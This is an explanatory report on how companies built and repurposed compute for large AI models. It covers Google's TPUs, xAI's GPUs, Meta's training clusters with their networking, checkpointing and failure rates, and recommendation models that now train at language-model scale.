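Google designed its own AI chip before language models were a large part of its business. Around 2013 its engineers worked out that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognized their speech could double the computing its data centres needed. So they designed the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip specialized for the matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on. Google had TPUs in its data centres by 2015. The first version could run trained models but not train them, and its early uses included RankBrain, a system that helps order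 search results.

Search ranking differs from recommendation because the user types a query, but the two use similar models. Norman Jouppi and his colleagues at Google found that simple layered networks, the family to which the early ranking models belonged, made up 61% of the work on the company's TPUs in July 2016. Google's second TPU, announced in 2017, could also train models.

The fourth version, TPU v4, included small processors called SparseCores, which Google added to handle the embedding-table lookups in recommendation models. Jouppi and colleagues reported in 2023 that SparseCores made embedding-heavy models run five to seven times faster while using about 5% of the chip's area and power. Standard language models have little use for them, but Google still trained PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. It also used a large fleet of the same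 chips to train the biggest model in the first Gemini family in 2023.

Jouppi and colleagues also published a rare breakdown of which kinds of model used the chips. Recommendation and similar models took 27% of the third-generation TPUs in April 2019 and 24% of TPU v4 training in October 2022, while the share of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, rose from 21% to 57%. The two counts cover different chips, and the first includes inference, so the trend is rough. The transformer share also includes smaller models such as BERT, which Google uses in search. Transformers gained mostly from older types of network for speech and images, whose combined share fell from 45% to 14%, and recommendation kept about a quarter of what was very probably a much larger fleet.

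Google provides the best evidence outside Meta for reuse of designs, data centres and software. Some TPUs very probably ran recommendation jobs and then language-model jobs, since both used the same generation of chip, but the breakdown covers whole generations rather than individual chips, so it can't confirm this. There is little sign that Google had a surplus like the one Zuckerberg described. Google expected to use neural networks in many of its services, and language models were one of the later uses.

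### X and xAI

Twitter had a much smaller recommendation system to draw on. When the company published the code in March 2023, it described a ranking network with about 48 million parameters and said that building one feed took 220 seconds of CPU time, divided among many machines. The dense parameters in Meta's models at the time already required far more arithmetic, and Twitter's description did not imply a large stock of idle GPUs.

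Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and Business Insider reported in April 2023 that he had since purchased about 10,000 GPUs for one of its two remaining data centres. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* described the project as a generative AI that Twitter would train on its own data. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs for Twitter A.I. project*, sources said the GPUs could be used to improve search or advertising. The two accounts are compatible, since a language model can be used in a search engine. But if Musk bought the GPUs for generative AI from the start, using them for a chatbot would be the original plan and not repurposing.

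Musk set up xAI as a separate company in 2023, and it introduced its AI assistant, Grok, that November, as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune. It isn't clear how much of Grok's training, if any, took place on Twitter's 10,000 GPUs. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, had said in September that xAI had signed a contract to train its model in Oracle's cloud, so xAI had at least one other source of computing power.

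Who owns the chips is an especially poor guide to how they are used among Musk's companies. In June 2024 CNBC reported, citing Nvidia emails, that Musk had asked Nvidia to send X and xAI 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on. These chips did change purpose, but they had been reserved for a car company, not a recommendation system.

The original 10,000 GPUs soon mattered little, because in 2024 xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI bought X in March 2025. X's recommendation business clearly gave Grok a stream of fresh posts and a ready audience. It probably contributed little compute, and there is no good evidence that any of that compute had previously been used for ranking.

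### Developers with no recommendation business

OpenAI and Anthropic have built frontier models in other companies' data centres, without ever running a social network or large advertising system like those that filled Meta's clusters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a Microsoft cluster, and in May 2020, two years before Meta's overhaul, Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. Anthropic has rented chips from Google and Amazon.

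The separation isn't complete, because some of the rented equipment was developed partly for recommendation. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would get access to as many as one million of Google's TPUs, a line of chips that Google had already spent a decade developing, partly for ranking and recommendation. A developer can therefore benefit from a platform's earlier investment by renting its chips.

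DeepSeek had its own chips because its parent, High-Flyer, is a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. The fund built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the US restricted the chip, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that impressed Tencent's executives, on 2,048 H800s. The final run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, roughly one-eleventh of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3 model, though that figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

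High-Flyer followed a path much like the platforms'. Its profitable business needed chips for models that predicted prices rather than clicks, bought them early, and ended up with equipment and engineers that could turn to language models. But DeepSeek didn't train V3 on the fund's old machines. It used a later chip for that run, and has said that it used A100s for smaller experiments before R1. The fund's first cluster was most useful for gaining experience.

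These examples show that a company can reach the frontier without a recommendation business if it has another way to get chips, staff and money. It is harder to tell how much existing recommendation clusters helped the platforms that had them, because those platforms' profits would have paid for GPUs anyway, and Tencent explicitly funds Hunyuan from its profits. The best argument that the clusters themselves helped is that they saved time during the H100 shortage of 2023.

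| Company | Which kind of repurposing | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Sites, software and staff; possibly surplus chips and existing GPUs | Strong that it had the chips and skills; circumstantial for any transfer from ranking |
| Tencent | A shared stockpile, closest to surplus chips | Strong that executives divide GPUs between ads and language models; no documented move from ads to Hunyuan |
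| Google | Chip designs, sites and software; very probably existing TPUs | Strong for shared designs and chip generations; indirect for individual chips |
| X and xAI | None established | Weak; press reports suggest that X bought its GPUs for generative AI |
| DeepSeek | Existing GPUs and staff, from trading instead of recommendation | Good for the origin of the first cluster; V3 trained on newer chips |
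| OpenAI and Anthropic | None | Strong; both relied on cloud companies |

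## What had to change before the infrastructure could train language models

When Meta went from training jobs of 128 GPUs to jobs of 2,000 and then 4,000 in 2022, a single job could fill a cluster that engineers had laid out for many small ones. Ranking jobs grew more slowly, and *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reported that most still used between 8 and 256 GPUs.

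### Two clusters of 24,576 GPUs

Meta already had two kinds of cluster, but neither suited a model the size of Llama 3. Both used remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write into another's memory without involving the processors at either end. The production clusters used RoCE, which carries RDMA traffic over Ethernet, the ordinary networking standard in data centres. Meta had built RoCE clusters for four years, but the largest had only 4,000 GPUs. The research clusters used InfiniBand, a specialized network technology that Nvidia sells. They had up to 16,000 GPUs, but they were poorly integrated with Meta's production systems, and their design predated the H100 GPU.

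Meta could not tell which network technology would work better at the next size up, so in late 2023 it built two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, one using RoCE and the other InfiniBand. It designed the RoCE cluster to be quick to build. The InfiniBand cluster had full bisection bandwidth, so any half of the GPUs could send data to the other half at full speed.

Meta sized each cluster to use all the power in one data-centre building, typically in the low tens of megawatts. At 700 watts each, 24,576 H100s draw about 17 megawatts, not counting the processors, switches and fans around them.

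Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on the RoCE cluster and smaller ones on InfiniBand, and reported that the two networks performed equally well on these jobs after tuning. This result was useful because Meta had a lot of Ethernet equipment and engineers who knew how to run it. Meta also used Ethernet to connect its later, much larger clusters.

### Power, cooling and floor space

Data centres built to the design that Meta had begun in 2022 were still years from opening, so the new GPUs had to go into air-cooled buildings. Meta modified Grand Teton, its own eight-GPU server, to run each H100 at 700 watts with a newer type of memory. Because there was no time to change the buildings' cooling, the engineers had to redesign the server's mechanical and thermal parts and then retest the whole machine before deploying it in large numbers.

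Air cooling worked, but the GPUs slowed slightly in the midday heat. This made throughput vary by 1 to 2% over the day during the Llama 3 run, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

A large job also draws power less evenly than many small ones. Small jobs pause at different moments, so their demands average out. When thousands of GPUs in one job stop together to save their work or wait for data, the data centre's power demand can swing by tens of megawatts in an instant. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" describes this as an unsolved problem.

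Space in the data halls was limited, so Meta moved out the readers, the servers that fetch training data and prepare it for the GPUs. This made room for as many GPU racks as the power supply allowed.

Language models probably made that move easier. Llama 3's 65 terabytes of text, spread over a 78-day run, comes to about 10 megabytes a second for the whole cluster, which a good home broadband connection could carry. Recommendation training uses tens of petabytes of user data, so it depends much more heavily on readers. Video and images need far more bandwidth than text, so the advantage shrinks as language models train on them.

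### Storage and scheduling

The heaviest load on storage came from checkpoints, which are saved copies of a training run's state. If a job fails, engineers restart it from the latest checkpoint. In the Llama 3 run, all the GPUs saved at the same moment, each writing between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes.

Meta gave the cluster 240 petabytes of flash storage on 7,500 servers, managed by Tectonic, the file system it already used for recommendation data. The system could sustain 2 terabytes a second and peak at 7. If all 16,384 GPUs had saved the full 4 gigabytes each, writing the checkpoint of about 65 terabytes would have taken 33 seconds at the sustained speed. Meta (2024) nonetheless described checkpointing that ran in hundreds of milliseconds across thousands of GPUs. The GPUs presumably copied their state to the server's main memory and resumed training while the slower write to storage finished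 in the background.

Meta also had to change how it assigned GPUs to jobs. Its existing scheduler, MAST, handles all of its machine-learning training and chooses a region for each job and its data. According to the USENIX conference abstract (2024), demand for GPUs from high-priority jobs in the most overloaded region was 2.63 times the supply before MAST and 0.98 times the supply after. MAST solved the problem of spreading thousands of jobs across regions, but a job with 16,384 GPUs also needs them arranged properly within its building.

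The building's network had three layers. Each rack held 16 GPUs, 192 racks formed a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods formed the cluster. Within a pod, every GPU could communicate at full speed. Between pods the network was oversubscribed by a ratio of 1:7, so if all the GPUs in a pod sent data to other pods at once, each would get a seventh of its normal bandwidth. Gangidi and colleagues explain that Meta added the top layer because training language models required more GPUs than one pod could hold.

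Meta then gave the scheduler the position of each server in the network, so that it could divide a job between pods to send the least traffic across the top layer. One copy of Llama 3 needed 128 GPUs and 24 copies fit in a pod, so only the exchange of gradients between copies had to leave the pod. Before these changes and the routing work described below, Meta measured network performance on its large clusters at 10% to 90% of the ideal. Afterwards it was consistently above 90%, as it had always been on small clusters.

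Some of the software hadn't been built for so many GPUs. Starting a large job could take hours because the GPUs first had to form the groups in which they would communicate. Meta found several bottlenecks in PyTorch, its machine-learning software, and cut the start-up time to minutes.

### Balancing the traffic

Ranking models and language models strain a network in different ways. In a ranking job, the all-to-all exchange sends many separate streams of data between every pair of GPUs, which spreads the load fairly evenly over the available links. But bursts can pile up when several streams reach one switch together. In Meta's measurements of 128-GPU jobs, all-to-all exchanges filled about 66 megabytes of buffer memory on each rack switch, compared with 13 for all-reduce operations. Language models use fewer and larger streams, and the difficulty is keeping them off the same link.

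Ethernet switches normally choose a link for each stream by hashing its addresses, which is much like choosing at random. Suppose four GPUs each send one large stream and the switch has four links. The chance that every stream gets its own link is 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. Otherwise, at least two streams share a link and take at least twice as long, and the whole training step has to wait for them.

Meta tried several remedies on its ranking clusters first. It fixed the path of each stream in advance, which worked when one job occupied every server in a rack, but training could slow by more than 30% when a job had only half a rack. As an expensive stopgap, Meta doubled the capacity of the links leaving each rack. It then built a central controller that recalculated the routes about every 30 seconds, based on current traffic and the positions of the jobs. In benchmarks, the controller was 5 to 10%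 faster than an improved version of the standard method.

Meta chose not to use the controller for language models. It performed poorly when several links failed at once, which happened more often than the engineers had expected, and the extra layer of switches would have required much more computation. The language-model clusters used the improved standard method instead. Communication software split each transfer into 16 smaller streams, which the switches distinguished using an extra field in each packet. Ranking jobs needed only four streams because their traffic was already well spread. In tests, the improved method made all-reduce operations up to 40% faster.

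Gangidi and colleagues also turned off the standard congestion control on their newest networks, because it was difficult to tune and brought little benefit. Instead, they had the receiving GPU signal when it was ready for more data, and used switches with large buffers to absorb the remaining congestion.

Meta's experience with ranking jobs was more relevant to training language models than the difference in scale suggests. A GPU in a huge language-model job never exchanges data with all the others at once. In the main Llama 3 configuration, each GPU's largest communication group was the 128 GPUs that shared data parallelism, the size of a typical ranking job in 2022. Meta's engineers already knew how to make that many GPUs communicate well, but they had much less experience keeping 16,384 GPUs working for weeks.

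### Why failures dominate at scale

Web companies learned to run cheap, unreliable machines by building software that hides hardware failures. If a server dies while someone is loading a page, another server can answer the same request. A language-model training job has no such fallback because its GPUs work in lockstep.

The Llama 3 team counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, mostly for maintenance, and 419 were unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected ones had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, and GPUs and their memory accounted for most of these. Automatic systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant work by engineers.

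Unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours on average (1,296 hours ÷ 419), or about once every 51,000 GPU-hours. If a GPU's chance of failing doesn't depend on the size of the job, the average time between interruptions is 51,000 hours divided by the number of GPUs. A 128-GPU job would then stop about every 16 days, and a 129,000-GPU job about every 24 minutes.

Each failure also stops more GPUs as jobs get larger. If Meta had used the same 16,384 GPUs for 128 separate ranking jobs, it would have seen about as many failures, but each one would have stopped less than 1% of the cluster.

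Checkpoints limit the damage, but saving them takes time. Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the average time between interruptions and T the time between checkpoints. Saving uses up a share C/T of the run. An interruption comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys T/2 of work, and the share lost this way is T/(2M). The total is

C/T + T/(2M),

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. This gives the rule that John Young published in 1974:

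T = √(2 × C × M).

For Llama 3, C is the 33-second write from above and M is 3.1 hours, or about 11,100 seconds. The best interval is then √(2 × 33 × 11,100) ≈ 855 seconds, or roughly 14 minutes, and the run loses about 7.7% of its time to saving checkpoints and repeating lost work. The table applies the same rule to other job sizes. The last column replaces the 33 seconds with a half-second pause, in line with the faster checkpoints Meta described.

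| GPUs in the job | Time between interruptions | Best checkpoint interval (33 s to save) | Time lost (33 s to save) | Time lost (0.5 s to save) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 days | 2.7 hours | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 13 hours | 29 minutes | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 14 minutes | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| 129,000 | 24 minutes | 5 minutes | 22% | 2.7% |

Recommendation teams could give checkpoint speed less attention because it hardly matters at 128 GPUs. With 129,000 GPUs, slow checkpoints would waste more than a fifth of the cluster's capacity. That estimate assumes that the storage system grows along with the cluster.

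The table leaves out restart time. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) found that restart time at Meta grew with the size of the job. Opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds at 98,000. A full recovery at the larger size took up to ten minutes. They estimated that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, leaving eight minutes of useful work in each 18, or 44%.

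The solution was to restart only part of the job after a failure. Engineers divided the GPUs into groups of thousands, each running a copy of the model, so that the healthy groups could continue while a failed one recovered. The recovering group fetched the current state directly from a healthy one and contributed a gradient of zero until it had caught up.

In a test on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, 12 copies of the model each ran on 8,192 GPUs, and each failure stalled the whole job for only about three minutes. An 18-minute period with one failure includes eight minutes at full speed, seven with 11 of the 12 copies working and three at a standstill, for about 80% of the possible output.

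This also meant that stored checkpoints were needed only after a full shutdown, since most recoveries drew on a healthy copy. Meta's new system could therefore reasonably write a checkpoint every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, even though that is longer than the expected time between failures. The interval would be far too long if every failure sent the whole job back to the last checkpoint.

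Salpekar and colleagues could run only one short experiment at full scale. To check whether losing copies harmed the finished model, they trained much smaller models on 256 GPUs and saw brief fluctuations but no lasting difference. They acknowledged that these results might not carry over to the largest runs.

A faulty GPU may keep running but produce wrong numbers, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. In an earlier job on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors of this kind caused 37 interruptions, which Meta traced to seven servers after investigations lasting hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped to enormous values.

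Routine maintenance had to change as well. Meta updates its fleet with "maintenance trains", which take a small group of servers out of service, apply all the pending updates and move on to the next group. Larger groups interrupt a big job less often but leave more GPUs idle each time. Meta weighed this trade-off with its AI teams and chose different group sizes for AI clusters than for ordinary servers.

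### How much reliability improved

Meta says it worked with partners to cut the rate of interruptions by a factor of about 50. It bases this on "normalized" metrics and does not give the starting rate.

Other figures allow a rough check. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites Meta's training log for OPT-175B, a language model released in 2022. The log records more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running, cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with 1,024 GPUs. For the newest hardware, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports GPU-hours per interruption directly. The table converts the other figures to the same unit.

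| Training job at Meta | GPU-hours per interruption | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 992 GPUs | About 8,000 | *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* |
| 1,024-GPU job | About 8,000 | *TrainMover* |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | About 51,000 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Later job, about 32,000 GPUs | About 83,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Estimate for 100,000 GPUs | About 30,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |
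| Muse Wonder, on the Prometheus cluster | About 47,000, later over 54,000 | Lee and colleagues |

These figures show a six- to tenfold improvement between the first two jobs and the best later ones. A 50-fold improvement from 8,000 GPU-hours would mean 400,000, far above anything in the table. If a 50-fold improvement ended near the level of Llama 3, it must have started at about 1,000 GPU-hours, when a job on 4,000 GPUs would have stopped every 15 minutes. That is believable for the first weeks of 2022, as Meta expanded its jobs from 128 GPUs to 4,000, so the claim may well be true of Meta's worst period.

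A second version of the claim doesn't settle the matter, because it compares a count with a percentage. Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* reported Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice-president of engineering, as saying that daily interruption rates fell "from hundreds to under 2%".

The improvement has not been steady. The estimate for 100,000 GPUs is worse per GPU than the result for Llama 3, and the first Prometheus runs were only about as good. One likely reason is that each new cluster uses new hardware. Meta has found that some common faults, such as bad cables and GPUs that their server can no longer detect, are most frequent early in a machine's life.

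### Five data centres emptied

The two 24,576-GPU clusters had used up what one building could power, and Meta's researchers still wanted more compute. The company's usual site has five or more identical buildings next to each other. Meta emptied five working data centres at one site, installed 129,000 H100s in them within months, and joined them together. Each building held about 26,000 GPUs, close to the size of one of the earlier clusters.

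According to Converge Digest's report of Song's talk, Meta moved the buildings' existing work elsewhere, dug trenches for new optical fibre, quadrupled the network capacity and designed robots to move the racks. Meta described the buildings only as production data centres, so they may have held recommendation systems, ordinary web servers or both.

The buildings had to work as one cluster, although the links between them were slower than the links inside them. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta trained Llama 3 in a single building and its successor, Llama 4, on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Those buildings were very probably at this same site. Meta confined the types of parallelism that need fast links to one zone of a building, spread pipeline parallelism across zones, and used only data parallelism, which tolerates delay best, between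 buildings.

In that arrangement, 11.3% of the traffic went between buildings. The slowest 1% of those messages took at least 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building.

The network rules, including the decision to do without standard congestion control, came from the earlier RoCE clusters. Li and colleagues did not expect that decision to last as distances grew. They tested links with up to 500 kilometres of fibre and found that the best layout depends on the model. In a model built from many specialized parts called experts, the volume of gradients grows with the number of experts, so running the pipeline between buildings can become better than exchanging gradients between them.

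### Prometheus

Meta's next cluster, Prometheus, is in New Albany, Ohio. Lee and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the site had been an ordinary data centre running web traffic two years earlier. Meta has finished the first phase and used it to train its Muse family of models, including Muse Wonder. The cluster now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Meta plans about a million. Meta also plans a larger cluster, Hyperion, which it expects to start opening in 2028 and eventually to reach five gigawatts.

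Prometheus combines older data centres, new ones designed for AI, rented space in neighbouring facilities and weatherproof tents. Mint's *America’s data-centre backlash puts the AI boom at risk* described six giant tents, powered by gas turbines, on what had recently been farmland.

Meta kept air cooling for Llama 3 but switched to liquid cooling for the GPUs in Prometheus. The earlier racks held 16 H100s, which together drew about 11 kilowatts. In the newer systems, 72 GPUs work as a single unit that draws 120 to 140 kilowatts. Meta's older buildings have no liquid cooling, so it installed four extra racks per unit that circulate coolant past the chips and release the heat into the hall's air. Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026) reported that the buildings designed for AI also use liquid cooling.

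At this rate, a million GPUs would need 1.7 to 1.9 gigawatts, and the next generation of hardware will use more power per GPU. Meta calls Prometheus a one-gigawatt cluster, so either the finished site will draw well above a gigawatt or Meta is counting its GPUs differently.

A new layer of Ethernet switches, called backend aggregation, connects the buildings. The capacity between two regions is 16 to 48 petabits a second (Meta, 2026). At 800 gigabits a second per GPU, that is enough for 20,000 to 60,000 GPUs to communicate at full speed, a small part of the planned total. Some of the buildings are more than 100 kilometres apart, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, so Meta keeps the most urgent communication within each local network.

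Failures remain the main constraint on the size of a single job. At the latest rate of one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, a job on a million GPUs would lose a GPU or server about every three minutes. Restarting 98,000 GPUs took longer than that. Hardwareluxx reports that each group of 72 GPUs includes eight spares, and that Meta can isolate a failed copy of the model and restart it on other hardware, much as Salpekar and colleagues proposed.

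Goodput is the share of time in which a job makes useful progress. For Muse Wonder, Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85% in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Goodput was above 90% in the later stage of reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and learns from its results.

### What Prometheus inherited

Several systems behind Prometheus are older than Meta's language models, but most weren't specific to recommendation. Meta is extending MAST and Twine, which manages its servers, to run training jobs across distant buildings. It developed Twine and the storage system Tectonic for the whole company, and Meta (2025) still listed Tectonic as part of the storage for AI training in the Llama 4 period.

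Grand Teton, the server that Meta used for Llama 3, followed the general layout of ZionEX, the A100 server that Mudigere and colleagues used for recommendation models in 2021. The network design also came from recommendation work. Meta gave its early GPU clusters a "backend" network for training, separate from the one that carried data from storage, so that each could develop at its own pace. This separation later let engineers enlarge the training network for language models without rebuilding the rest of the data centre.

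Meta has kept Ethernet but is replacing the protocol that runs over it. In August 2026, it released MetaRoCE, a protocol for clusters of up to a million GPUs (Meta, 2026). Meta never carried over the traffic controller it had developed for its ranking clusters.

Converted clusters can still run ranking jobs. Gangidi and colleagues list ranking and content recommendation alongside generative AI among the uses of Meta's RoCE clusters. But the all-to-all exchanges in a classic ranking job need full bandwidth between all its GPUs, while a language model's gradient exchanges can use slower links at the top of the network. A classic ranking job therefore runs well on a language-model cluster only if it fits inside one pod. At 3,072 GPUs, a pod was larger than nearly all the ranking jobs Meta was running in 2023 needed.

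## Recommendation models that now train at language-model scale

By 2026, Meta was training its main ads model on several thousand GPUs, in jobs that can span more than one pod of its network. Two Meta papers from 2024 had shown that recommendation models keep improving with more compute if engineers design them differently. The new designs borrowed from language models, so ideas began to flow back to the recommendation systems that had originally funded the GPUs.

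### Why the classic models stopped improving

Platforms used to enlarge their recommendation models mainly by enlarging the embedding tables. *Wukong* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) calls this sparse scaling and describes two problems with it. More rows store more about each user and video, but they don't help the model combine features. New chips also mostly add arithmetic speed, which table lookups can't use.

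Dense scaling instead adds computation to the layers that combine features. A classic DLRM multiplies vectors in pairs, so it can directly capture that a user and a video are a good match, but not that they are a good match on a phone on a Saturday morning. Wukong repeats the pairing step. Its first layer combines up to two features and turns the results into new vectors, which the second layer pairs to combine up to four features, and a third layer combines up to eight.

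The team tested this on 146 billion examples from Meta, each with 720 features. Predictions kept improving as the team increased the computation per example about a hundredfold, to more than 100 billion FLOP. The most compute-intensive production model that Mudigere and colleagues described in 2021 used 638 million FLOP per example.

### A user's history as a sentence

Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, reported that the quality of Meta's classic models levelled off at about 200 billion parameters. They rewrote each user's history as one sequence that alternates items and actions (repair video, watched to the end, dance clip, skipped). To rank items, the model predicts the action that follows each one, much as a language model predicts the next token. In the earlier stage, which finds candidates to rank, it predicts the next item instead.

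Meta's model, HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Unit), is a modified transformer. Through a process called attention, each position in a transformer's input sequence draws information from other positions, weighted by their relevance. Ordinary transformers scale these weights to add up to one, which hides how many relevant events there were. Someone who has watched fifty bicycle repair videos is probably keener on bicycles than someone who has watched two, so HSTU skips that scaling. In Meta's ranking test, a plain transformer failed to train. A newer variant of the kind used in LLaMA trained stably but was slightly less accurate than HSTU and took 1.5 to 2 times as long.

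Zhai and colleagues measured ranking quality by normalized entropy (NE), the model's prediction error divided by the error of always guessing the average rate. Lower is better, and a score of 1 means that the model has learned nothing beyond the average. Their fitted line was

NE = 0.549 − 0.0053 × ln C,

where C is training compute in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP) per day. Every doubling of compute therefore lowers NE by the same amount, 0.0053 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0037. Meta considers a reduction of 0.001 significant, because it generally improves the company's main product metrics by about 0.5%.

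The pattern held across a thousandfold range of compute. Over 365 days, training the largest model used nearly as much compute as training GPT-3, so recommendation models in 2024 had reached the scale of language models in 2020. Spread over a year, however, GPT-3's training would occupy only about 50 H100s at 20% MFU, and the largest Llama 3 model took more than 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

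In live tests, the new ranking model raised Meta's main engagement metric by 12.4%. It needed 285 times as much arithmetic as the classic model, yet Meta could serve more requests per second with it because it processes a user's history once and reuses the result for many candidates. Classic models could still perform better when compute was scarce, because they used features that hundreds of people had refined by hand over several years.

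### Scaling laws since 2024

ByteDance, Alibaba, LinkedIn and others soon built sequence models of their own. *RankMixer* (2025) describes a model that now ranks the whole Douyin feed. It replaces attention with an operation that mixes information between tokens using less computation, and it raised time spent in the app by 1%. *TokenMixer-Large* (2026) describes its successor, which ByteDance tested at up to 15 billion parameters for Douyin's ads and put into live use at 7 billion. The live model is probably smaller because it has to return results within a fraction of a second. If these counts cover only dense parameters, as seems likely, the live model has at least 700 times as many as Facebook's typical model of 2018.

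Kuaishou, a rival short-video platform in China, went further with OneRec. Instead of narrowing down candidates in stages, OneRec produces its recommendation directly, one token at a time. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it first gives every video a short code:

1. A model that understands images and text turns the video into a set of vectors, which training adjusts so that videos with similar audiences end up close together.
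2. The system finds the nearest entry in a fixed list of reference vectors and records its number.
3. It subtracts that entry and repeats the search on the remainder with a second list, then a third.

Each video gets three numbers, from coarse to fine. If each number came from a list of 8,000 entries, the three together could distinguish 512 billion videos. Videos about bicycle repair would tend to share the first number and differ in the others. OneRec reads a user's history and predicts the three numbers in order, as a language model predicts words.

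OneRec used ten times as much arithmetic as Kuaishou's old ranking model, but its operating costs were 10.6% of the old system's. More than half of the old system's serving resources had gone to communication and storage. OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps when its report appeared. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a simpler design that cut computation by 94%, which let Kuaishou scale the model to 8 billion parameters. As the model grew, its error closely followed a scaling law.

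Researchers at Meta worked on getting more quality from each unit of compute. Attention uses the most compute because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length, so a history of 16,000 events requires 256 million comparisons in every layer. In *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Ding, Course and colleagues (2026) merged each item with its action, which halved the sequence and reduced attention compute to a quarter. They also limited which events each event is compared with, and ran some layers on only the most valuable part of the history. In training, quality improved more than five times as fast with added compute as in the original HSTU. Meta trained the resulting 18-layer model on several hundred H100s and reported engagement gains of 4 to 8%.

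HSTU relies almost entirely on a user's history, but ads also depend on other information, such as the advertiser's goals. *Kunlun* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of input and reports twice the scaling efficiency of Meta's previous best design. It found that earlier designs of this kind used only 3 to 15% of a GPU's peak speed, partly because their many small, irregular calculations left the GPU waiting for memory. The table shows how much utilization has risen.

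| Model | MFU in training |
|---|---|
| Kuaishou's earlier ranking model | 4.6% |
| Earlier designs combining history and other features | 3–15% |
| OneRec | 23.7% |
| Kunlun, on Nvidia B200 GPUs | 37% |
| GEM, Meta's main ads model | 20–25% |
| Llama 3 405B | 38–43% |

Researchers have since found similar patterns in other settings. *WHALE* (2026), which combines Wukong and HSTU, kept improving as histories grew to 15,000 events, the longest in its data. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested more than 40 changes to models, data and training methods, and a power law fitted the results every time. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (2026) cites a production system that kept improving as histories grew to 10,000 events.

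These laws can also save compute. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) explains that companies use most of their recommendation compute to test candidate changes, each of which needs a full training run. The gap between two candidates changes smoothly with scale, so small runs can predict which will perform better at full scale. On two ranking models, this cut testing compute by 79 to 88%.

The evidence for scaling is still weaker than it is for language models. Companies test on private data, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments, and the ranges tested are often narrow. Kunlun's main comparison covers a thirtyfold range of compute per example, and Hou and colleagues warn that scores at different sizes aren't comparable because the models used different features. *PRISM* (2026) found that doubling the length of a history multiplied the gain by about 1.38, but it only tested histories of 26 to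 240 events. More compute probably does help recommendation models reliably, but with diminishing returns that depend heavily on the design.

### GEM

Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is the largest recommendation model whose training a company has described in detail. Meta launched it in 2025 and credited it that year with increasing ad conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases) by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's feed.

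GEM has trillions of sparse parameters in its embedding tables and billions of dense ones. It learns from people's activity on ads and ordinary posts. The version Meta described in November 2025 used Wukong layers for facts such as a user's location and an ad's format, and transformer layers for the user's history. The model alternated between the two so that each could refine the other. The 2026 version uses the Kunlun design.

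GEM is used to train hundreds of smaller models, which handle users' requests and choose the ads. Running GEM itself for every ad would be too slow and expensive. Some of the smaller models learn to imitate GEM's predictions (distillation), and others reuse its internal vectors or some of its parameters. GEM's predictions become less accurate as people's behaviour changes, so a small additional network corrects them against recent results before the smaller models learn from them.

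Meta also keeps training GEM on new data after the main run ends. Developers usually do a language model's main training run only once, but an ads model loses value if its training data doesn't include this week's ads.

In the 2025 post, Meta reported a 23-fold increase in effective training compute from 16 times as many GPUs and a 1.43-fold rise in MFU. The 2026 post, *Training GEM at LLM Scale*, describes another fourfold increase in total training FLOP over 12 months. MFU doubled to 20–25% over the same period, so about half of that growth came from better use of the chips, which GPU counts don't measure.

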